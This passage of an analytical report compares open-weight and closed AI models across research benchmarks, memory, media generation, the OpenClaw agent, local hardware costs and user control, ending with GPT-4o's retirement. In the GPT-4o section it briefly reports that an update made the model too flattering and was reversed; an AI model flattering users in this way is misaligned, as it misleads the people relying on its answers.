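*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) compares 16 research systems, and the researchers had no model of their own in the test. They start from a Wikipedia article, follow its links up to three steps to build a tree of related facts, and have Claude Opus 4.8 turn part of the tree into a question. They then check how much of the tree each report covers. Breadth is higher for reports that cover many branches, and depth is higher for those that follow a branch a long way. Overall coverage for each question is the geometric mean, √(breadth × depth), so a report that is weak on either scores low.

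| System | Weights | What it searched | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | Live web | 57% |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | Live web | 51% |
| OpenAI's o3 Deep Research | Closed | Live web | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Live web | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Copy of Wikipedia | 45% |
| MiniMax M3 | Open | Copy of Wikipedia | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | Copy of Wikipedia | 43% |
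| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Copy of Wikipedia | 39% |

GLM-5.2 scored four points below a research tool that OpenAI had launched more than a year earlier, even though the open models had the advantage of searching a copy of Wikipedia, the source of the answer key. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 48% with that copy and 37% with Alibaba's own web search. If the open models in the table gained the same 11 points from Wikipedia, they would score 28% to 34% on the live web, well below every American system that searched it. But Qwen's two set-ups also organised the research differently, so better software may explain some of its gain.

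Claude's lead is less certain than it looks, because another Claude model wrote the questions. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with the open model Kimi K2.6, Claude's lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points.

*Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that open-weight research agents trail closed ones slightly. That seems about right for someone who can pay for a good search service. Open agents are also easier to check. According to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Tongyi shows its search queries, the pages it retrieved, its interim summaries and its reasoning, while Gemini shows only the addresses it visited and summaries of what it found.

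### Memory

A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations. The program around it saves notes, finds the relevant ones and adds them to the text the model reads next time. Any competent model can use such notes, so open-weight models are at little disadvantage for memory.

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to a user's past chats in April 2025. Berkeley researchers had published MemGPT, code for storing and retrieving memories, four months before the first test, but it was a tool for programmers rather than a finished assistant for ordinary users.

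OpenClaw, an open-source agent, keeps its memory in text files. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Agents Unleashed*, one file describes the user, another describes the agent, and others contain rules for its behaviour and notes on its tools. The user and the agent can both edit the files, so the user can correct a wrong note in a text editor. The files remain when the user switches to another model. ChatGPT users can delete memories, but OpenAI decides how the assistant selects and uses them.

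Independent comparisons of complete memory systems are scarce, so the four-month lead in the table doesn't show which assistant remembers better. A good model helps because it has to identify which notes matter. In Lambert's experience, open models become unreliable sooner than closed ones as their context grows, which suggests that long histories may cause them more trouble.

### Images and video

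Open image models have stayed close to commercial ones since 2022. OpenAI gave invited users access to DALL·E 2 that April and started charging for it in July, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August. In blind votes on LMArena in October 2025, Tencent's open-weight HunyuanImage 3.0 took first place for generating images from text, ahead of Google's model. Such votes mainly measure whether people like a picture, so the ranking may not hold for someone who needs an exact diagram or the same face in twenty images.

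The choice of commercial launch date changes the measured lag most for video. Tencent published HunyuanVideo six days before OpenAI opened Sora to paying customers, so the lag measured from Sora is zero. Measured from 2023, when the start-up Runway began selling text-to-video, the lag is about a year and a half. Commercial developers have since moved ahead again in some respects. Google's Veo 3 added matching speech and sound effects in May 2025, nearly eight months before the release of the weights for LTX-2, an open model that also generates sound with video.

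In ChatGPT, a user can edit a generated picture by typing "make the coat red". Many users of open image models work in ComfyUI, a program in which they connect boxes for the model, the prompt and each processing step. This gives them much more control over the result, but they have to learn how the parts fit together. Licences can also restrict how they use a downloaded model. FLUX.1 Kontext came with a non-commercial licence, and HunyuanVideo's licence excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

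### OpenClaw and the always-on agent

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which could use a web browser for a customer. The same week, ByteDance published UI-TARS, an open-weight model that reads screenshots and decides where to click and what to type. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, ByteDance reported a score of 24.6% for UI-TARS and OpenAI reported 38.1% for Operator.

A year later, an open project was in the lead. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of what became OpenClaw in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and can send emails, manage files and run commands. It went viral in January 2026, and by early March it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of programmers' interest.

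Early reviews disagreed about how well OpenClaw worked. MacStories' *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* reports that it was controlling music, lights, to-do lists and Gmail within a week. Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*, which uses one of the project's earlier names, calls the simple installation the high point of the experience. OpenClaw also had serious security problems, partly because it needs such broad access.

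Larger companies soon followed. Willison (2026) describes Gemini Spark, which Google announced in May, as an OpenClaw competitor. The OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that now looks after the project, says Microsoft built its Scout agents on OpenClaw's code and Nvidia made a version that installs with one command and runs Nvidia's own open models. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February and launched its own always-on agents, called Dots, on 29 September, eight months after OpenClaw became popular.

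*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each of OpenAI's Dots gets its own computer and browser in the company's cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. An OpenClaw user has to provide a computer that stays on and set up the connections, but can choose the model and read the code.

At first, that model was often closed. MacStories used Claude Opus 4.5, and *Agents Unleashed* lists Claude Opus and Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B as the default choices. In March, Anthropic limited the use of Claude subscriptions in open agents. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) told users who had lost access to switch to an open model, hosted or on their own hardware. Because the model was replaceable, their agent could keep its files and connections.

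By December, cheap models from Chinese developers dominated the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page lists the ten models that processed the most text for that agent over a month.

| Developer | Models in the top ten | Tokens | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 1 | 3.03 trillion | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.91 trillion | 34% |
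| MiniMax | 1 | 1.41 trillion | 17% |
| Z.ai | 2 | 0.69 trillion | 8% |
| Nvidia | 1 | 0.35 trillion | 4% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0.13 trillion | 1% |

All of these developers except OpenAI usually publish weights, though the most popular model, Step 5 Preview, may not have been downloadable yet. The list leaves out anyone who connects directly to Anthropic or OpenAI or runs a model at home. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* also notes that the list measures adoption, not quality. An always-on agent processes a lot of text when checking for new messages, so its owner has good reason to use a cheap model for that and save an expensive one for harder jobs.

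OpenClaw's success also created technical and logistical demands that its volunteers struggled to keep up with, as Osawa and Drew describe in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*. By July the foundation had hired a team of ten and was counting 4.5 million new agents a week, many of them probably short-lived. OpenAI is one of its major donors, and Steinberger, who works at OpenAI, still makes the main technical decisions. OpenAI has promised to keep the project independent, and the licence lets others continue developing the code if it breaks that promise. Users can also switch to Hermes, another open-source agent. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reports that Hermes overtook OpenClaw in daily use on OpenRouter.

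### Why fewer open models reach production

People who enjoy experimenting may put up with an unreliable agent, but a company's customers usually won't. A May 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData suggests that developers have more trouble turning open models into finished products than closed ones. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that, of 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models, 71% used closed models and half used both.

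Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in software in real use, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Multiplying these rates by the adoption figures gives the shares of all the developers with a model in production, which are about 40% for open models and 45% for closed ones.

Mozilla lists the obstacles that 1,411 of the developers named:

| Obstacle | Share naming it |
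|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Evaluating or comparing models | 18% |
| Fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Integration with existing systems | 18% |
| Documentation or learning resources | 17% |
| Model performance | 17% |
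| No major challenges | 12% |

Mozilla concludes that "the gap is tooling, not capability", and it has some good evidence for the first half. Model performance tied for last among the obstacles developers named. Developers who had given up on open models also named operational problems more often than those still using them. The two groups named cost and compliance about equally often.

SlashData also argues from company size. Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models rises only from 53% to 57%. If money or expertise were the main problem, large companies should have been able to solve it.

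The second half of the claim, that capability isn't a cause, doesn't follow. The shortfall is 12 percentage points, and 17% of developers named performance. Poor performance could explain the whole shortfall if it kept most of those developers from releasing a product, or none of it if they released one anyway, and the published percentages don't show which happened. Explaining a difference between open and closed models would also require knowing how often users of closed models face each obstacle.

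Limited capability may explain some of the cost problem. By Mozilla's own figures, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the frontier on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. A developer who needs a stronger model has to pay for more hardware, and might then tick "infrastructure costs" instead of "performance". The survey also may not count developers as users if they tried an open model and found it too weak before they started building.

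The survey's mix of respondents could also widen the gap. The 51% production rate for open models is lower than SlashData's figures for professionals at companies of every size, so the full sample must include people who finish products less often, probably hobbyists and students. If they prefer free models, they would pull down the open rate however good the tools were. The gap between open and closed models is one point at small businesses but about 16 at large enterprises. Large companies often require security audits and compliance with health-privacy rules, which Mozilla says closed providers include by default. Better programming tools alone wouldn't remove that advantage.

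Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla promotes open models and that its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy. That is a reason to be careful with the headline, but not to reject the survey data. In Mozilla's own announcement, Álvaro Ruiz Cubero of SlashData says that the problem isn't "purely" one of model quality, and the survey supports this more cautious claim. Tools that are hard to use probably account for a large part of the shortfall, and weaker models may also contribute.

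### From developers to consumers

The survey covered people who build applications, so it doesn't measure how many consumers use open models or how satisfied they are. Some consumers already use open models without knowing it, in apps whose makers chose the model. They benefit from a cheaper model but have little control, because the app's maker can still change the model and see their data.

Some of the surveyed developers' obstacles hardly matter to people who run their own assistant, since a household doesn't need to serve thousands of customers or pass a security audit. Maintenance and support are probably worse problems at home, where nobody is paid to fix a broken connection and the user, unlike those developers, may not know how to write code.

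Money also affects how quickly open products improve. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. If both estimates are right, closed models bring in about twelve times as much revenue per unit of use. OpenAI can spend some of that revenue on app connections and customer support, while an open project often depends on volunteers and donors. A better guide to what consumers are missing would be a survey of people who had installed an open assistant, asking how many still used it three months later and why the others had stopped.

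## What runs on a machine the user owns

The best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer, so the models that people can run at home trail the best open models, which themselves trail the frontier. In April 2026 the leading closed models scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). The best open model scored 51, and the one that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin was running on a laptop scored 37. The limit on size therefore accounted for 14 of the 20 points between his model and the frontier.

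### How much memory a model needs

A computer can run a language model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in fast memory. In a desktop PC this means the memory of the graphics card (GPU), which rarely exceeds 32 gigabytes. Some newer machines, including Apple's laptops and Nvidia's small DGX Spark, have one larger pool that the processor and the graphics chip share. The weights need roughly

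$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 35 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

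At 4 bits per weight, the first two fit on a good graphics card and the third fits in a computer with 128 GB of shared memory. K3 would fill the memory of 44 of the largest gaming cards.

Developers usually publish a model with 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation rounds each parameter to a coarser value that needs fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and one set of 16 for the whole model would be too crude. Quantisation programs therefore split the parameters into small blocks and choose a scale for each block. If the 32 parameters in a block lie between −0.07 and 0.08, the 16 values can be 0.01 apart, and a parameter of 0.0234 becomes 0.02. The file also has to include the scales, and a 16-bit scale for every 32 parameters adds half a bit to each, so a "4-bit" file has about 4.5 bits per parameter.

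Some 4-bit formats use more than four bits per parameter. The full version of Qwen3.6 27B takes up 55.6 GB. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) describes running a 4-bit version at home that takes up 16.8 GB, or about five bits per parameter, because its format keeps some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Moonshot's own files for K3 already average about 4.5 bits, so a user can't shrink K3 to a third or a quarter of its published size, as with most other models, without rounding its parameters very coarsely.

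Moderate rounding lowers quality only slightly. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, found that a 4-bit format lowered quality by 2% to 4% and let consumer cards produce 1.6 times as much text per second. noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* describes a more heavily rounded version of GLM-5.2 that runs on three Sparks. It mixes 4-bit and 2-bit formats and takes up 272 GB, or just under three bits per parameter. Rounding this heavily generally hurts the output more, so GLM-5.2's published scores may not hold for this version.

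### Why memory speed matters

To produce one token, the computer has to read every parameter that the model uses for it. With a single user, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the speed of the memory sets an upper limit:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

A DGX Spark can read 273 GB a second from memory. Qwen3.8 27B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for each token, and the machine has to read the model's whole 17 GB 4-bit file each time. This limits it to at most about 273 / 17 ≈ 16 tokens a second.

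Qwen3.5 35B is larger but has a much higher speed limit because it is a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, a small built-in network selects a few groups of parameters (the experts) and skips the rest. Each token uses only about 3 billion of the 35 billion parameters, or 1.5 GB at 4 bits, which raises the limit on a Spark to about 180 tokens a second. Buterin measured 60, because time also goes to reading the earlier text, to the arithmetic and to inefficient software. All 35 billion parameters still have to be in memory because the next token may need different experts.

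Such models suit machines like the Spark, whose memory is large but not very fast. But skipping parameters makes a model less capable for its size. The dense Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, five points more than the 35-billion-parameter model and the same as a model with 122 billion parameters that uses 10 billion at a time. The software company Quesma also recommends the dense version of Qwen3.6, the next generation, which it describes as slower but more powerful.

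Even 16 tokens a second is faster than most people read, but it feels slow when the model reasons at length before answering. Generating 5,000 tokens of reasoning takes more than four minutes at 20 tokens a second and less than one minute at 90.

### Epoch AI's estimate for gaming cards

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how far models that fit on one top gaming card trailed the frontier. They first worked out how large such a model could be. Besides the weights, the card must hold a record of the conversation so far, known as the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Somala and Emberson allowed about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens of conversation and about 2 GB for other software needs. That left room for roughly 27 billion parameters on Nvidia's 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion on its successor, the 32 GB RTX 5090.

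They then collected the best scores of open models within these limits. They drew one straight line through those scores over time and another through the frontier scores, and averaged the distance between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 7.4 months |
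| LMArena (blind votes by users) | 12.4 months |

Epoch therefore concludes that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year, give or take a few weeks. The lag is longest on LMArena, but it was shrinking, as ratings of home-sized models rose by 125 points a year and frontier ratings by 80. The release-day rule gives a shorter lag for Alibaba's July 2025 update of Qwen3 30B, the home-sized model with the highest LMArena rating in Epoch's data. Its rating was 1,382, which OpenAI's o1 had passed less than eight months earlier.

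Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. The allowance of 8,000 tokens is also tight. Reasoning models could already average 20,000 tokens per answer, which Epoch estimates would require a KV cache of about 16 GB. On the 32 GB card, that leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Newer models can need much less memory per token, and users can also compress the cache, but anyone choosing a model for long documents should leave a few gigabytes free.

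Epoch AI had not repeated the study by November 2026, but Artificial Analysis' results suggest that the study's conclusion still held in April. Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on its index, the same as GPT-5 at the medium reasoning setting, and GPT-5 was then eight months old. DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger open model from December 2025, had also scored 42, so on this index the lag between the large open model and the smaller one was four months at most.

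The small models earned their points on different tests, though. Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 on agent tasks, 55 to 46, but was much worse at recalling facts. On AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for wrong answers, it scored −42 to GPT-5's −10. Longer reasoning doesn't help much with recall, because a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts.

### Buterin's laptop

*My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) describes an attempt to do as much as possible without giving private data to an AI company. Buterin tried two Qwen3.5 models on three machines.

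| Machine | Memory for the model | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an Nvidia 5090 | 24 GB | 90 tokens/s | Too large |
| Laptop with an AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro | 128 GB | 51 tokens/s | 18 tokens/s |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 60 tokens/s | 22 tokens/s |

Buterin finds anything below 50 tokens a second too annoying to be worth it, which rules out the larger model on every machine. The Nvidia laptop gave the smoothest experience. The AMD laptop had more bugs, and the Spark was disappointing because it was slower than a good laptop and he had to reach it over a network.

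A free program called llama-server loads the model and answers requests from other programs on the same computer. It accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's or Anthropic's paid service, so software written for those services can generally use the local model instead. Buterin tested this with Claude Code. Small differences between programs like llama-server can determine which models run. Ollama, a popular alternative, couldn't fit Qwen3.5 35B into the laptop's graphics memory, but llama-server could.

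For agent work, Buterin uses pi, the simple agent program on which OpenClaw is built. It runs in a sandbox with access only to chosen folders, and it needs approval before it messages anyone else. Pi can query SearXNG, which combines results from many search engines, and it can read a folder of notes and another containing all of Wikipedia and various technical manuals. The second folder, about a terabyte, lets Buterin work offline and look up many things without sending the questions to a search engine. It should also help with the weak factual recall of small models, at least when the agent looks something up.

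The agent doesn't always do so. In one demonstration it gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km, when the true figure is 2,768 km.

In programming, the results depended on how common the task was. Qwen3.5 35B wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake correctly at the first attempt. It failed to write code that turns data into a point on the elliptic curve BLS12-381 in Vyper, a little-known language for Ethereum programs. Buterin repeatedly asked it to fix its mistakes, tried to write the code by hand, then gave up and sent the problem to Claude, which solved it at once. This is weak evidence because it is only one task, but it is consistent with the longer lag that open models show on unfamiliar problems in private tests. Buterin also considers laptops and this model too weak for an agent that keeps improving a codebase on its own.

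Buterin's comparison of research tools was similarly informal. He put one question to Local Deep Research, a free program that imitates ChatGPT's research feature, and to pi with SearXNG, then had a language model judge the answers, and it rated pi's higher. He had already found Local Deep Research's answers bland and the program hard to install.

Speech recognition was the easiest job and worked without the graphics card. The remaining mistakes hardly matter if a language model processes the text afterwards. Making a picture with Alibaba's Qwen-Image took 58 seconds on the Nvidia laptop. Making a five-second video with Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 took about 15 minutes on the same laptop and about five times as long on the AMD laptop, where the faster software didn't support that model.

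Buterin distinguishes bounded tasks from open-ended ones. Transcription, summaries, translation and grammar checks already work well on much weaker laptops, and even on phones. For serious programming and intellectual work, Buterin still uses remote models and proposes ways to reveal less to them.

### Better small models by August

Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B on 14 August under a licence that allows almost any use. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), one point less than GLM-5.2 and the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have at least 28 times as many parameters. Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, scored 58 (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*). GPT-5.5 had scored 55 in June and was 113 days old when Qwen3.8 27B came out, so the small model's lag on this index was at least 3.7 months,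 and may have been longer if an earlier closed model had also reached 52.

These scores make Mozilla's September figure of a 23-point gap between the frontier and the best model for a single graphics processor look out of date. The leader stood at 60 or slightly higher, so the gap implies that the best single-card model scored around 37 to 40. Qwen3.8 27B fits on one card and scores 52, which would cut the gap to about ten points, the same as Mozilla's figure for a whole server. Mozilla probably hadn't counted it because it was only two weeks old. But 23 points is a fair measure of what a home user had to give up in the spring, when Buterin's model was 20 points behind.

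Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model 20 points on a newer version of the index, down from 52. The company adopted harder tests in the autumn and the other models lost points too, so the drop doesn't show that the gap widened. The individual test results are more useful for seeing where a small model falls short of K3, the best open model of the summer.

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Kimi K3 |
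|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| AA-Briefcase (business projects, Elo) | 1,391 | 1,548 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work, Elo) | 1,427 | 1,686 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 5.4% | 23.4% |

The two sets of Elo ratings come from slightly different versions of the tests, so they are only roughly comparable. Taken at face value, the GDPval-AA ratings mean graders would prefer K3's work about 80% of the time. On the latest version of Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.8 27B completes only 5.6% of the tasks. The second lag is a few months for jobs that resemble the older tests, but K3's example suggests it is much longer for professional documents and hard science.

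The small model often declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. It answered only 17% of AA-Omniscience's factual questions correctly, but it declined to answer 71% of the rest, compared with 49% for K3.

### Using one at home

In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running the model's 17 GB version on a MacBook Pro and a DGX Spark, each with 128 GB of memory. With pi, the model explained how logins work in a large software project and wrote a working program to convert its own session log. It also located two pelicans in a photo almost exactly. Willison thinks it would have competed with the best closed models a year earlier, which agrees with Epoch's estimate.

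Speed was the main complaint. Willison got 15 to 30 tokens a second, about what the memory of these machines allows, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produces 74. The default setting adds to the wait because it has the model reason at length about everything. A drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took 21 minutes and 22,276 tokens of reasoning. With reasoning off, it took just over two minutes and looked worse. On Artificial Analysis' newer index, the low reasoning setting scores 16 points, compared with 20 for the default, and uses 40% fewer tokens. Turning reasoning off lowers the score to 10, so the low setting seems the best compromise for a slow machine.

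Part of the wait is avoidable. Qwen3.8 27B includes a small predictor that guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model checks the guesses together. When the guesses are right, the computer reads the weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. This made the model about 72% faster on Willison's Spark. The wait was longer for the programming site Pedal Assist Coding, which found that on an older Mac Studio the model took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet for some work, mostly because it wrote so many tokens.

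Georgi Gerganov, who created the software behind llama-server, used the previous version, Qwen3.6 27B, almost every day for a month and a half. Willison (2026) quotes Gerganov calling it helpful for "small mundane tasks" and "nothing really impressive". By December, Artificial Analysis was recommending a newer Alibaba model, Qwen4 35B A3B, over Qwen3.8 27B. The "A3B" in the newer model's name indicates that it uses 3 billion parameters at a time, so it should run several times as fast on the same machine.

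### What the hardware costs

The RTX 5090, which cost just under $2,500 when Epoch AI made its estimate, is hard to justify as a way to save money. Alibaba charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens to run Qwen3.8 27B on its own servers, so $2,500 buys 833 million output tokens. A card producing 60 tokens a second around the clock would need more than five months to generate that many. Someone who generates 100,000 tokens a day would need 23 years to recover the card's price, or nearly nine if each output token comes with ten input tokens, as it easily can with an agent. These estimates exclude the cost of electricity and the rest of the computer, but also the card's value for games or video.

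Hosting companies can charge so little because they serve many people at once. Each time a server reads the model's weights, it can produce one token for each of dozens of users, while a home computer has to read all the weights to produce one token for a single user.

Hardware costs rise steeply for larger models. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Osman says GLM-5.2 can run on a DGX Station (an under-desk workstation) or a server with eight professional graphics cards. Holding K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights alone would take 13 DGX Sparks. K3 also uses 104 billion parameters, or about 58 GB, for each token, so it would produce fewer than five tokens a second unless the machines could split the work of reading those parameters.

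People with more memory don't always run larger models. A programmer who writes as arknill has two DGX Sparks and a desktop with an RTX 5090, and runs models with 35 billion parameters on all three, using each machine for a different kind of work.

The newsletter writer figue estimates in *Conversations-32* that the hardware for a local setup comparable to Claude would cost $250,000. Over five years that is $50,000 a year, about 20 times the price of Anthropic's subscription at $2,400 a year, and the model would still be weaker. This is a rough estimate for one person, who would leave the machine idle most of the time. Buterin suggests that people who can't afford a good laptop buy a computer with friends and connect to it remotely. If twenty people split figue's machine, each would pay about $2,500 a year, close to the price of the subscription, but they would have to trust whoever looks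 after it.

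## What the lag leaves a user able to control

People who can't run a good model at home still have alternatives to a closed app. They can use an open model on a hosting company's servers, or run a small model locally and have it call a stronger remote one for hard tasks. The table shows how much control each arrangement gives and how far it lags the frontier.

| Arrangement | Choose | Keep | Inspect | Change | Confine | Lag |
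|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed app | The developer's current models | Until the developer retires it | Answers, sometimes a summary of the reasoning | Instructions and settings | The developer sees everything | None |
| Hosted open model | Any model a host offers | The weights for good, the service while a host offers it | Weights and reasoning, but not the host's set-up | Instructions, agent software, sometimes further training | The host sees everything it receives | 3–6 months, more for long agent tasks |
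| Local model | Any model that fits in memory | As long as the user likes | Weights, reasoning and software | Everything | Data can stay at home | Roughly 4–12 months, more for hard science |
| Local model that calls a remote one | Both models | The local one | The local one | The local one | The remote company sees what the user sends | Little or none on tasks sent to a frontier model |

A local model gives the most control in every column except the first, because a home machine can't run the largest models. Moving from a closed app to a hosted open model mainly lets the user keep a model, since they can switch hosts, but it hardly improves privacy.

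Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store their own copy of a model's weights, because the developer can update or withdraw the download. They also recommend recording the hardware and software they use, because both can affect the output. The same precautions make sense for anyone who relies on a particular model.

Inspection is useful when a wrong answer could do harm. Someone asking about a medical symptom, for example, may want to know how sure the model is. If they have the weights, they can check the model's probabilities. In a closed app they can only ask, and Michaelov and colleagues point out that the figure in the reply may not match what the model computed. Few people will examine a model themselves, but they can benefit when researchers do.

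Combining a local model with a remote one can also save money. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré) describes Minions, an earlier Stanford project in which a small local model works with a frontier model on the user's documents. Minions cut the cost of using the frontier model by a factor of 5 to 30 with little or no loss of quality.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days after its launch in May 2024. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after protests. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models offered more control over warmth and tone, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

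These are understandable reasons for a company to drop a product. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% still meant hundreds of thousands of people. Free users couldn't select GPT-4o, so its share was higher among users who could.

Users had little control over GPT-4o even before OpenAI retired it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and then reversed the update because the model had become too flattering. It also reports that in September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. After the retirement, old conversations continued with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Custom versions of ChatGPT built on GPT-4o also moved to newer models automatically,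 although business customers could keep GPT-4o in theirs until April.

Developers who paid for direct access kept GPT-4o longer, but only in older versions. On 17 February, OpenAI withdrew the version that matched the one in ChatGPT, which it had never offered as a fixed copy. The most recent fixed copy dates from November 2024. OpenAI will shut down that copy and the August 2024 one on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Versions that developers trained further on their own data will stop working the same day.

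Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6,270 accounts. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, about 20% asked for more say over which model people use and when it changes. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or independent use, for example through open weights. The hashtag attracted committed supporters, so the posts are weak evidence of what the average ChatGPT user wants. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini and hasn't finished checking its reliability. OpenAI will also shut down that model in January, which will make the classification hard to repeat.

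People protested for practical reasons as well as emotional attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first removal and found that 27% expressed some kind of attachment to the model. Other people had built their work around how GPT-4o behaved, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

In October 2026, a GPT-4o supporter proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights as an archive and keep the training data and methods secret. The supporter compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe (量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026).

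Open models had passed GPT-4o on general tests long before then, but this didn't help people who wanted its particular manner. Someone who cares about keeping a model has to choose an open-weight one from the start. For example, OpenAI will switch off its hosted Whisper speech recognition service in February 2027, but it published Whisper's weights in 2022, so anyone with a copy can go on using the model.

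OpenAI can now remove models from ChatGPT before open models catch up with them. It removed GPT-5 from the app on 13 February 2026, six months after launch and more than two months before Kimi K2.6 became the first open model to outscore it on Epoch's index. GPT-5.1 was available there for about four months. But developers can use GPT-5 until 11 December, nearly eight months after K2.6 came out.

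### When an older model is good enough

Many people who accept the lag lose little by it. If GPT-5 was good enough to draft a contract or explain a tax form in the autumn of 2025, an open model of the same ability can do that job today, even if a better model has since been released.

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows when this argument works. Suppose the best closed model leads the best open one by eight points, the average gap in early 2026, and the tasks have a slope of 0.21, like the ARC-AGI puzzles.

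| Difficulty of the tasks | Open model's score | Closed model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points below the open model's ability | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Halfway between the two models | 30% | 70% |
| 30 points above the open model's ability | 0.2% | 1% |

The closed model is much more useful only for tasks near the frontier, because both models nearly always succeed on easy tasks and nearly always fail on very hard ones. As open models improve, more tasks become easy for them. At 14 points a year, a task would take about 21 months to move from the middle row to the top one, so an open model can take much longer to become good enough at a task than to catch up with today's closed model.

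Even in the top row, the difference matters for an agent that works through many steps, because the open model fails about five times as often as the closed one. If a job has 100 such steps and a single failure ruins it, the open model finishes 23% of the time and the closed one 76%. These figures exaggerate the difference, since real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, but they help explain why open models can seem as good as closed ones in a chat and do much worse on a long programming job.

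### When other people have newer AI

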